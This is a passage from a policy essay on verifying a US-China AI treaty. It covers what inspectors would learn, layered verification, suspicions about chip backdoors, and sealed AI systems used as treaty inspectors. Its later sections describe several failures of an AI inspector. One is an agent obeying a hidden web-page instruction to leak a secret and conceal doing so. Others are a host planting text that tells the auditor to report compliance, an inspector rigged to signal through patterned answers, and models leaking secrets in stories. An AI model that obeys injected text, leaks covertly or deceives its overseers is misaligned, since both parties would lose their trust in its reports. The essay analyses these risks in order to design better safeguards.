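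Scher and colleagues concede that no government is ready to sign this treaty, and that verifying it could leak sensitive information. A milder treaty might drop the prohibition and keep only the declarations and monitoring, but inspectors would still have to look at most of the same things.

### What each check would expose

Inspectors would begin by counting chips. Like the count of missiles and launchers in Kelley's report from Rechitsa, a chip count is the compliance information itself, so no cover can hide it. A rival would learn from it how much the host can train and how quickly. It would also confirm where the chips are, which matters to anyone planning sabotage, though companies often announce large data centres and satellites can see them. Unlike a missile base, a data centre may serve thousands of unrelated customers, so inspectors could learn about their business too. *Verification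 for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible as a best practice.

Inspectors can use power records to check how much computing a laboratory declares. A thousand H100s working at half their rated speed perform 5 × 10²³ operations in about twelve days. If a laboratory declares a run of that size, but its power records show that the chips worked at that rate for twenty-four days, the inspectors would need an explanation for the other twelve. A competitor could use the same records to estimate how efficiently the laboratory uses its chips and when its next model is due.

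Network records range from harmless to very revealing. Inspectors could learn little more from the volume of traffic between chips than from the electricity meter, but the content of that traffic can include parts of the model. A device that reads the content would be much more like the antennas hidden in UNSCOM's camera relays than a seal on a door.

The training code would show a rival how the laboratory builds its models. Scher and colleagues cite research that improvements in method cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. They also estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. At a threefold improvement a year, six months of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 1.7. An inspector could memorize a single technique that saved that much, and it could be worth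 as much as the whole American lead if the lead lay only in methods.

Centrifuge designs are an enrichment plant's nearest equivalent to training techniques, and the IAEA's rules protect them. But a state that steals a centrifuge design still has to make precision parts and run the machines for years, while a rival laboratory could test a stolen training technique within days on chips it already has.

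Some information about training may be less sensitive than laboratories suggest. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that the leading companies in both countries probably already understand how compute, data and model design affect a model's abilities, so publishing industry-wide figures would be unlikely to change who is ahead. That is plausible for industry averages, but inspectors checking code against a list of approved techniques would have to read individual companies' code.

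A model's weights are the most dangerous thing an inspector could take, because whoever copies them has the model. American inspectors at Rechitsa could learn a great deal about SS-20 missiles without acquiring one. A thief at an Iranian enrichment plant would have to move heavy containers, and inspectors would notice the missing uranium. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fit on a two-terabyte portable drive, and copying them would leave the owner's weights in place. The thief would need chips to run the model, but far fewer than it took to train it.

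The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues forbids inspectors to take storage devices or data out of a training facility. But the host must also send checkpoints to the technical body when asked, so the inspectorate would still get copies of the weights. The draft promises robust security at the technical body but leaves the details of monitoring to an annex that has not been written.

Their proposed limit on training would make a leak less harmful. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. Both are over the limit, and anyone can download their weights. A checkpoint stolen from a permitted run would therefore have used less compute than either of these models, although better methods could still make it more capable. A leak could do more harm under the milder treaty, which has monitoring but no limit, because the checkpoint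 might belong to the best model in the world.

Inspectors who interviewed staff could learn things that are not in any file, and would collect names, roles and perhaps complaints about employers. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the most advanced research, so a list of them would be valuable to a rival that wanted to recruit or blackmail them. Iran's unproven accusation that the IAEA gave Israel the names of Iranian scientists shows how a government that feared war might see such a list, though AI researchers would be more likely to be offered jobs than attacked.

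People matter even more if a treaty limits research as well as training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that research needs relatively few chips and leaves little other physical trace. It suggests monitoring published papers, as the IAEA does with scientific literature, and protecting whistleblowers. It also suggests international search warrants for buildings, files and computers, perhaps approved by an international judge whom the host country has accepted. The judge would protect the host from speculative searches. But searching a laboratory's computers for one forbidden project would also expose all the permitted ones, because inspectors would have to open files to find out which were relevant.

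### When the host is a company

At a missile base, the government that signed the treaty owns what the inspectors see, but most leading AI laboratories belong to companies, which would not sign the treaty themselves and have competitors at home as well as abroad. An American laboratory might worry as much about an inspector who used to work for another American laboratory as about one from Beijing. Inspectors who had worked for a competitor would be hard to avoid, given the shortage of qualified people.

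The chemical industry faced a similar problem, but its inspectors can often just check whether a banned substance is present. An AI inspector who asks whether a run used only permitted techniques is asking about the company's main trade secret.

A single check can also expose the secrets of several companies. The laboratory that trains a model may rent its chips from a cloud provider, which bought them from a designer such as Nvidia. Opening the machine to prove what the laboratory did could reveal the provider's network or the designer's circuits. If either company objected, the laboratory could not settle the matter by itself.

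### Proposals that show inspectors less

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, inspectors have to confirm both that a host's declarations are true and that it has not hidden other large uses of compute. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification. The last column of this table draws partly on the paper's warnings and partly on the record of earlier inspections.

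| Layer | What the checkers need | What the host might fear |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs that the chips keep of their own activity | A supplier has hidden something in the chip |
| Taps on the network | The data that chips send each other | The tap passes on the model or the code |
| Sensors such as power meters | Measurements, and a trusted set of chips to check them against the declared work | The checking needs checkpoints and training data |
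| Whistleblowers | Staff who are willing to report | Reports include secrets unrelated to the treaty |
| Interviews | Access to staff | Questions go beyond the treaty, or interviewers abuse lie detectors |
| National intelligence | Nothing from the host | The host cannot know what the agencies collect |

According to Baker and colleagues, a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, and several together would catch more cheating. Negotiators could therefore bargain over which layers to use. For example, a host that distrusted foreign chips could offer power meters, and one that guarded its staff could offer network taps.

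In the third layer, checkers rerun parts of the declared computation. If a host divides a training run into a thousand segments and lies about a hundred of them, checkers who rerun twenty at random have about an 88 per cent chance of hitting at least one false segment. To rerun a segment, though, they need its starting checkpoint and the data used in it. Baker and colleagues therefore want the reruns done on chips that both sides have physically secured, so that nobody can carry the material away. Such a cluster would be an information barrier, like the box that measures plutonium and shows two green lights.

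Baker and colleagues think hosts could probably get round the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress on a list of open problems. The other three layers (informers, interviews and intelligence agencies) need much less preparation, so governments that agreed to verification tomorrow would have to rely mainly on them. These are also the methods that most resemble spying. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could compromise secrets and concentrate information and power. Their safeguards include thorough vetting of taps and sensors, and a requirement that several parties approve any enforcement through the monitoring equipment.

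Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training over many small data centres, better methods keep increasing what a given amount of compute can do, and armies and intelligence services use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. They call the transparency-security trade-off the central political challenge for some agreements.

They propose installing simple, single-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building another data centre that both sides have checked. The hardware would supply evidence of what a host's chips had done. The shared centre would analyse that evidence with methods that keep it private, and report to the other side whether the host had kept the rule. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on computation in data centres today, but five years of serious effort could make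 it possible.

This would come close to the third party that Coe and Vaynman imagined. Both governments would first have to trust the centre. They could not get that trust by using a processor as old as the one in Kütt and Glaser's warhead detector, because a processor that old could not rerun part of a modern training run. The centre would also attract spies, since one inside it might reach every host's secrets at once.

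Scher and colleagues accept more exposure so that checks could begin sooner. They expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to chips at first, and hope that tamper-resistant features will reduce the visits later. The technical body would share information about declared runs with both the United States and China, but each would verify compliance for itself, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty, so neither would have to trust an international agency's conclusion.

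The arrangement is less equal for other countries. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve large runs in every member state, so a French or Indian laboratory would receive both teams. France and India could not send inspectors to California or Hangzhou unless the two powers admitted them to the treaty's ruling council. They would face the scrutiny that the superpowers accepted from each other but could not respond in kind if inspectors abused their access.

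The draft also counts cyber capabilities among national technical means, alongside satellites and signals interception, as long as states use them for verification consistent with the agreement. Older treaties protected satellites from interference, but satellites can only observe weapons, not take them. An intelligence service that broke into a laboratory's computers to look for forbidden training might also be able to copy the model weights. The host would have no good way to tell whether the intruder was checking compliance or stealing, and the intruder could claim the treaty's protection either way.

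In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Safe AI Forum, November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues group the possible methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure. They think the methods vary in maturity, and that finding ones acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and consultation with governments and companies. Joint development would help with the question of who builds the box, because each side could watch the other's engineers from the start.

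### Suspicions about chips

China has already accused Nvidia, the world's main AI chip designer, of building surveillance into its products. On July 31, 2025, the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip it sold to Chinese customers. According to the regulator's statement, quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. The statement also mentioned American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location. The regulator asked Nvidia for documents, but its statement did not describe any backdoor that Chinese engineers had found.

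TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes the lawmakers' proposal, the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. To stop smuggling to countries such as China, it would have required exported AI chips to carry location verification within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Beijing therefore had grounds to worry about future chips, even though it published no proof about the ones it had. Chinese officials treated this proposed form of verification as a reason to suspect espionage before any chip carried it.

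Nvidia has since developed location software that customers can choose to install. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, it estimates where a chip is from how long messages take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds, including the trip both ways, must be within roughly 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slower reply reveals little about location, because networks can add delays. A location estimate is much less than a spy would want, but the software also reports on the health and inventory of a customer's whole stock of chips, and the host would have to trust that it sends nothing else. Nvidia denies that such features give the United States access to secure systems.

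Ordinary maintenance software can reveal which chips a company uses. Lava, an Israeli security firm, identified 32 banned Nvidia B300 chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, through a tool that data centres use to monitor their own servers. Outsiders can often reach this tool, sometimes without a password, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Lava could not tell where the chips were. Nvidia called such smuggling insignificant but did not deny the finding. Lava learned which chips China Telecom was using, and that someone had evaded American law to get them, without anyone inspecting the company or tampering with its equipment.

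In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0. Reports differ on what that version requires. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the bill did not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and that existing security practices could satisfy it. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, a House committee on China said in a release that the bill would require location verification. Both could be right if the bill requires companies to verify locations but lets them do it without a tracker in the chip.

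That November the bill and two others gained support after reports that American intelligence suspected a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of spying for China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that senators cited the reports when they called for the bills, and that Beijing said the accusation was unfounded. Nvidia said its board had no reason to think anyone had compromised company secrets or national security. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that in December congressional leaders agreed to put the three bills into the annual defence act, which Congress still had to pass. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

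These disputes make it harder to verify a treaty through security features in chips. Chinese regulators suspect Nvidia of serving Washington, and American senators suspect that Chinese intelligence got close to its chief executive. Both would have to trust the company if its chips kept the logs for a treaty. China may also use fewer Nvidia chips. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that China was ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it could buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Commercial ambition explains that at least as well as fear of backdoors, but if China did switch to its own chips, each side would have to rely on logs from chips that the other had designed.

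### What laboratories and governments have agreed to

American AI companies have endorsed audits, though in cautious language. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page text expresses a belief that each company "should implement… four layers of controls and audits". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding agreements with companies for the US government pointed out that the text commits the companies only to meeting regularly to set standards and best practices, and that no law compels them to do the rest. Trump said the accord had "a tremendous self-policing aspect".

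A company worried about secrets can accept this kind of audit much more easily than a treaty inspection. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, notes that the accord neither requires companies to notify regulators of problems nor sets deadlines for reporting them. It adds that no federal law requires American developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous abilities. The six signatures therefore show that companies will endorse audits in principle, but they are little evidence of whether the same companies would open their code to officials, especially foreign ones.

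The Chinese government has more power over its companies but, according to the same commentary, has spread that power across several ministries and agencies. Many of the country's best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to companies' most advanced models or inspect their internal logs. Beijing has sent officials to laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. An inspector with the powers in Scher and colleagues' draft could see more of a laboratory in either country than most of that country's government advisers can now. Neither government is likely to let a foreign inspector learn more about its leading companies than it knows itself, so each would probably want its own access first.

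The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the dialogue would meet by November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to use it to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. By Bessent's account, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed when they met in Shenzhen on November 19 that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called for coordination against AI's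 safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Neither account mentions inspection.

The Shenzhen agreement would be especially hard for inspectors to check. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as barely verifiable now and only partly verifiable after five years of work. To prove that a person approves every major military action, a state would have to show a rival how its commanders make decisions. Leaders can easily make such a promise because nobody will ask them to prove they are keeping it.

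Even the incident channel raises questions of secrecy. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. He thought one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. A government reporting such a break-in would reveal that one of its laboratories had a system able to do it, and perhaps which defences had failed. It would have to judge whether the warning was worth the disclosure, and might send one too vague to use if it expected its rival to exploit the details.

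Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of September's summit might already be near the limit of what the U.S.-China relationship could bear. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* expects a gradual mixture of technical exchanges and political oversight, which could take a year or two to emerge, rather than a single arms control treaty. It points out that Beijing has no body with clear authority to judge the risks of the most advanced models. Even if both governments wanted to compare results, American testers would therefore not know whose assessment of a Chinese laboratory to accept.

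## AI systems as inspectors

A human inspector who has read a laboratory's training code leaves with whatever he remembers, but an AI inspector never has to leave the building. In the most favourable version of the idea, both sides examine an AI system before agreeing to use it, then run it inside the host's building on computers with no outside connection. The system reads the code, the logs and even the weights, but it can give only an answer from an agreed list, such as "compliant" or "not compliant". Afterwards, the two sides erase it.

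An AI inspector would be an information barrier for questions that no radiation detector can answer. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new verification tools could make rules on AI credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. No treaty provides for an AI inspector yet, so the evidence consists of designs and small experiments, mostly on problems from business and computer science.

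### A model as the go-between

In a classic cryptography puzzle, two millionaires want to know who is richer without telling each other how much they own. Cryptographers solved it long ago with mathematics. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose another solution, in which both millionaires give their figures to an AI model that can reply only "first" or "second" and keeps no memory of what it has read.

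Mathematical methods are better for comparing two numbers, because they come with proofs. Shumailov and colleagues, who work at Google, focus on questions that nobody can turn into a formula. In one example, a regulator wants to check that a company protects its customers' data, and the company wants to keep its software secret. They agree on a model, the exact wording of the question and two permitted answers. The model reads the company's code and database, and reports to the two parties only if it finds a violation.

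Cryptographers also have zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the report of a meeting of more than a hundred researchers, producing such a proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than the AI computation it checks, though the gap is closing. These proofs suit exact statements, for example that a particular model produced a particular output. A claim that code uses only approved techniques is not exact, because someone has to judge what counts as a technique. An AI inspector could make that judgment, but without a proof that it was correct. Shumailov and colleagues accept that their method's guarantees are weaker for this reason.

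### One inspection, from choosing the model to the appeal

Suppose a treaty allows only approved techniques in large training runs, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. A laboratory declares a run, and the rival government, acting as monitor, wants to know whether the code complies.

The two sides must first choose a model whose weights both can obtain. Secure hardware can prove that a particular program ran, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that this proof is of little use to someone who does not know what the program does. With the weights, each side can test its own copy on invented cases, some of which break the rule.

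AI inspectors need testing because a model can be discreet and still be wrong. Shumailov and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash a thousand random networks of 5 to 25 points and asked whether a colouring gave every pair of linked points different colours. It answered correctly only 35 per cent of the time. When it approved a colouring, it was right 83 per cent of the time, but it approved only 14 per cent of the correct ones. An inspector like that would fail most honest hosts. Newer models are much better, and even this one wrote a correct checking program more often than it judged a colouring correctly. An AI inspector should therefore leave exact checks to ordinary software and use its own judgment for the rest.

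Next, the two sides check the hardware. Many designs rely on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that hides its contents from the machine's owner and issues a signed statement of which program it is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that users have to trust the chip's designer and its management of the encryption keys, that protection against sophisticated physical attack is limited, and that the largest models do not fit in practice. Shumailov and colleagues add that the sealed mode of Nvidia's H100 cannot keep the contents of memory confidential or guarantee that nothing remains afterwards, so operators have to isolate the machine and cut its power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that such features need more research before regulators or treaty bodies can rely on them. Chinese regulators and American senators already suspect Nvidia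 of serving the other side, so its signature would do little to reassure either one.

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes that each side bring computers that it alone trusts. Both sets rerun parts of the declared work, and the two sides compare the results under controlled conditions. The two sides could use the same arrangement to run two copies of an AI inspector. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests another low-technology option, staffing a shared data centre with people who have little outside contact. This needs more political will but less research.

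The host then loads the evidence. In the design described in *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), the host first computes a hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It signs the list of hashes before the AI starts reading, and the inspection stops if a file doesn't match its hash. This prevents the host from swapping files during the inspection, but not from preparing false ones beforehand. The monitor therefore needs an independent record of what the chips did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device on the link between a data centre and the outside world that captures traffic for later checking.

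The wording of a question determines much of what the monitor learns. "Does the code use any technique that is not on the approved list?" reveals far less than "Which techniques does the code use?" The host will want to read each question in advance so it can refuse any that seek information unrelated to compliance. The monitor may prefer to keep its questions secret because they show what it suspects, as UNSCOM's requests for photographs did. The two sides could write a list of questions into the treaty and draw some at random for each visit.

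A simple program outside the model should block everything except the permitted words, because models are bad at keeping secrets when they can write freely. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), researchers gave eight models a secret number and asked for it outright 160 times. The models refused every time, yet the researchers could recover information about the number from their other output. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models that knew a secret word wrote short stories that never contained it. Given a story and two candidate words, another model picked the right one up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. A story involves hundreds of small choices, and the secret can influence any of them. A choice between "compliant" and "not compliant" leaves much less room for a leak. Rowstron also suggests sending every reply after the same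 delay, perhaps twenty minutes, so that the timing reveals nothing.

After the inspection, the two sides can erase what an AI inspector has learned, which they cannot do with a human. They do this by cutting the power, and can also destroy the machine for more assurance. The model's weights do not change while it reads, so each side's original copy contains no information about the laboratory. But the monitor can never take away the machine that gave the answer, so the two sides would want to pick that machine at random from several, as with warhead detectors.

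Finally, the host may dispute the answer. An AI inspector that wrongly accuses 1 per cent of honest hosts will make about five false accusations a year if it carries out 500 inspections. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the monitor treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation, and that cheating would be safer if hosts could blame anything suspicious on a malfunction. It recommends agreeing beforehand on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that ends with a finding of error or malice. For a dispute about training code, the steps might be a second model, then further questions, and then, only if the dispute remains unsettled, a few human experts reading the disputed file on the host's premises.

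### A trial on software

Rowstron, who works at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, built and tested a system close to this. The monitor runs an AI that plans the questions, and the host runs a server that provides files on request. An AI auditor between them is meant to run in secure hardware and can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The host limits the questions, typically to 40, and the auditor's file requests for each question, typically to 50.

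He used the system on the code behind 21 published computer science papers. The planner received a paper, and the auditor had to check whether the code did what the paper described and whether there was good evidence that the published results came from it. The auditor also had to assess whether the code was complete and of professional quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes.

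All 42 answers to the first two questions should have been yes, and 37 were. Rowstron checked the other five and thought the system had found real discrepancies. He then gave the planner a wrong paper each time, and all 42 answers were no. In an audit of his own project, the system found that he had not yet programmed a limit on questions that his draft described. An arms inspector must similarly compare a declaration with what is on the site.

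The other three questions went less well. They concerned only the code, so swapping the paper should not have changed the answers, yet 18 of the 63 did change. Rowstron calls this less than 20 per cent of the answers, which is true only if the total includes the two questions about the paper. For the three code questions alone, the figure is 29 per cent. He thinks most of the changes were on borderline cases. Under a treaty, such changes could be acceptable for "Is this good code?" but not for "Is this a banned technique?", so the treaty would have to define the banned techniques precisely enough to leave few borderline cases.

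The trial tested the auditor's judgment but not its secrecy. Rowstron only simulated the secure hardware, and the auditor sent what it read to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview over the internet because smaller models that could run locally were not as good. He calls this a significant compromise, and no laboratory would accept it for its training code. The code he used was already public, and some of it may have been in Gemini's training data. The AViD workshop treated the use of AI for confidential analysis as a question for future research.

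*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites recent work on minimal disclosure that demonstrates a way to measure and reduce leakage in six bounded verification tasks. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, does not think this shows that a whole treaty system could withstand a hostile state. In a bounded task, the researcher knows what the secret is and can check whether it leaked, but a laboratory may not know in advance which of its facts a rival would find useful.

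### How much a yes or no gives away

The case for narrow answers is that a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so 10,000 of them carry at most 10,000 bits, about as much as 200 words of plain text. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, contains 8 trillion bits, so a thief getting 10,000 answers a year would need 800 million years to copy it. But many things worth knowing take far fewer bits than a model.

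| What the monitor wants | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| The day next year on which a training run will start | 9 |
| Which of 1,000 data centres does secret military work | 10 |
| A 256-bit encryption key | 256 |
| A 200-word description of a training method | about 10,000 |
| A trillion weights at 8 bits each | 8,000,000,000,000 |

To find the date, the monitor would ask whether the run starts in the first half of the year, then in which half of the remaining days, and so on. Nine questions are enough because nine halvings can distinguish 512 days. The limit in Rowstron's design does not prevent this. Each answer is one of four options and carries up to 2 bits, so the 40 questions in a session can release up to 80 bits, enough for the date and the military site several times over. Rowstron says the limit makes it infeasible to reconstruct a 256-bit key. That is true of one session, but four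 sessions could release 320 bits, so a limit would have to cover the whole life of the treaty.

Fixing the questions in advance protects short facts, such as dates, better than limiting the number of questions, since the monitor can ask only what the treaty lists. But a rigged inspector could still send the monitor a message through its answers, for example by replying "unsure" when the truth is "compliant" in a pattern the monitor can read. Removing "unsure" as an allowed answer would make this harder, but it would also force the inspector to guess when the evidence is unclear. The host should want few answers and an explanation for any unusual one.

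### Better analysis and smaller disclosures

The sealed inspector is partly an answer to Vaynman's test of demonstrable control, since the host can check what leaves the room. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, she concluded that AI might make verification more effective and still make states less willing to sign agreements, because they would fear exposing new weaknesses. Using a model that both sides can download removes her objection about secret systems. Her point that nobody can fully explain such a model still stands, but if the room is sealed and the answers are short, the host can limit what gets out without understanding the model. The host's security then depends on the walls and the output filter, which are much easier to examine than a trillion weights.

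Daley objects that better analysis can later find more in answers that look harmless. He imagines a treaty under which the United States and China declare and monitor large training runs. Even if the monitor received only summary confirmations, their sequence might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of which chips were available, and when they failed, might show how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts could combine this information with satellite images, job advertisements and published research.

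A single confirmation by a treaty body could let a monitor estimate how much computing a data centre does on work the treaty does not cover. Satellites may already let the monitor estimate how much power the site uses. If the treaty body confirms that a run of 5 × 10²³ operations took place there in March, the monitor can work out how much computing the site gets from each unit of power. It can then apply that figure to the site's power use in every other month.

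According to Daley, this leads to a feedback loop in which a better monitoring system can make agreement less likely. A host that fears such inferences provides less data, which leaves the monitor less sure that the host is complying. Better analysis makes up for some of the missing data but also makes it harder to tell what else the monitor can learn, so the host assumes the worst. The monitor then asks for more access. Domestic opponents of the treaty can point to the remaining uncertainty and demand a higher standard of proof, which requires still more access.

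Daley gives no example of the whole loop happening, though parts of it are familiar from the Cold War. The loop is not inevitable, because a monitor with better tools might need less data to reach the same confidence and could ask for less. Much of what Daley describes would also happen without a treaty, since analysts can read job advertisements. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, only what the treaty adds counts against signing it.

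The effect of better AI also depends on where the analysis takes place. If the monitor's analysts study the raw records at home, better AI helps them both catch cheating and learn about the host. If a sealed inspector studies the records inside the host's building, better AI mainly helps catch cheating. The sealed inspector is therefore the strongest reply to Daley, as long as the seal holds and it gives few answers.

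Timing could still leak information, because a certificate after each run would show the laboratory's pace. The treaty body could instead issue one answer on the first of each month, covering everything since the last, even if there had been no runs. This could delay a warning by up to a month, though, and Daley argues that an alarm that comes after a laboratory has trained and copied a prohibited model isn't a warning at all. An exception for urgent violations would help, since honest hosts would still get one answer a month and only a suspected cheat would get one on another day.

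Daley wants agreements to require "filterability", meaning that the host can check what the monitoring collected, kept and passed on. He says it is only conjecture that this can work against a hostile state. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes software that would help with part of this check. The system must declare every outgoing request before sending it, so the owner of the data can later see exactly what left. In an inspection, the host would want to read each declaration before the request is sent and be able to block the request.

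### Who trained the inspector

A host that accepts the walls and the filter may still object to the model inside. If an American company trained it, a Chinese laboratory might suspect that the company had taught it to find violations in Chinese code. If a Chinese company trained it, Washington would worry that it had been taught to overlook them. Examining the weights does not settle this, because nobody can find a hidden instruction by reading a trillion numbers. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has vetted the model for backdoors.

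American inspectors under the INF Treaty could resolve a similar doubt with a physical measurement. The banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 had identical first stages, so inspectors measured neutrons to tell them apart. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes that no comparable measurement shows what an AI model will do. The article is about weapons, but an AI inspector has the same problem, because the two sides could test it on many invented laboratories and still not know how it will treat a real one.

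One way to guard against a rigged AI inspector is to use two, one chosen by each side, on the same evidence. If both return "compliant", the monitor can accept the result because its own model produced it too. If both return "not compliant", the host can hardly claim bias. If the results differ, the case goes to appeal, so a rigged model could cause a dispute but could not decide the outcome. This protects each side from the other's model, but not from a mistake that both models share, which is quite possible if their developers trained them on much the same text.

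### Misleading the inspector

A dishonest host can also influence the result, because AI systems can mistake text in a document for instructions. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* describes a demonstration in which a user tells an AI agent a secret and asks it not to pass it on. The agent then looks up opening hours on a web page that contains a hidden instruction to send the secret to a certain address and not to mention doing so. The agent obeys, and its reply to the user contains only the opening hours.

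The host could hide a line in its training code telling the AI auditor to report that everything is in order. Rowstron admits that he cannot filter out such lines without making the audit worse, since the auditor has to read the files. He relies on deterrence instead. The host may get a clean certificate, but it leaves evidence of the fraud, because the hashes force it to plant the text before the inspection begins and the signed record will show that the auditor read it.

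Rowstron thinks this is good enough where a court or a contract can punish the cheater. There may be nobody to do that between two great powers. The monitor would also need some reason to reopen a case that had been judged "compliant", but in his design only the host can read the full record.

Openness makes the problem worse. The host must be able to examine the AI inspector in order to trust it, but a host with a copy can rewrite its own files thousands of times in private until the inspector approves them. Shumailov and colleagues make the same point about using open models. If Iran read the IAEA's internal papers, as alleged, it would have learned some of the inspectors' questions. A host with a copy of an AI inspector could learn how the inspector would react to each possible answer.

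The monitor could reduce the host's advantage by agreeing to a pool of ten models and drawing one at random after the host has sealed its evidence. The host would then need files that fooled all ten to be sure of passing. If they fooled only seven, each inspection would carry a 30 per cent chance of drawing a model they did not fool. Evidence that the host did not write, such as power readings or captured network traffic, is a better protection, since it is much harder to plant persuasive text in a power reading. This evidence would still have to reach the inspector unaltered.

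An AI inspector may also do harm when nobody is attacking it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) warn that AI agents can expose or alter sensitive data during routine work, for example by taking unintended actions or failing to recognize that the data are sensitive. A host should therefore give the inspector copies of its files, without write access to the originals.

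### Records that outlast the inspector

Even if the AI inspector is erased after an inspection, appeals require a record of what it read and why it reached its verdict. A more complete record makes appeals fairer but also leaves more information to steal.

In Rowstron's design, the auditor writes a full log of the questions, its reasoning and the material it received from the host. It encrypts the log so that only the host can read it, then gives a copy to each side. The monitor would therefore take home an encrypted file containing parts of the laboratory's code, which it could keep for decades in the hope of stealing the key or breaking the encryption. A laboratory would be wiser to keep the only copy and give the monitor a hash, which is enough to show later that nobody has changed the log. The treaty would then have to treat a lost or altered log as a violation, because a guilty host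 would otherwise get rid of it. Even a hash could help a spy, who could compare it with a stolen file to learn whether the file is genuine.

Daley points out that a host has to consider what a rival could infer from stored data with future systems as well as today's. A modern system would get more out of a U-2 photograph than analysts could in 1992. Records of AI inspections could gain value in the same way, and faster. A host might agree to release power readings in 2027 after its own experts had found nothing sensitive in them, and a 2029 model might then work out from them how the laboratory trains its models. By then the host could not take the readings back. Some secrets would have lost their value in the meantime, since a training method can be out of date within two years, but the location of a military data centre would not.

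The two sides could set a date for destroying the records, but neither could prove that it had kept no copy. Only data that never left the host's building would be safe. The host has to assume that its rival will keep any other data permanently and study them again with each new generation of AI.

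## How AI-run inspection could be misused

A sealed room and a short list of permitted answers protect a host only if the people running the inspection respect them. American agencies misused UNSCOM by hiding extra functions in its equipment, using what it had lawfully collected for other purposes, taking sole control of its recordings, and withholding part of what they knew from its chairmen. Whoever ran a force of AI inspectors could do the same, though for each kind of misuse there is a condition that would prevent it or at least make it much harder.

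### Functions the supplier hides

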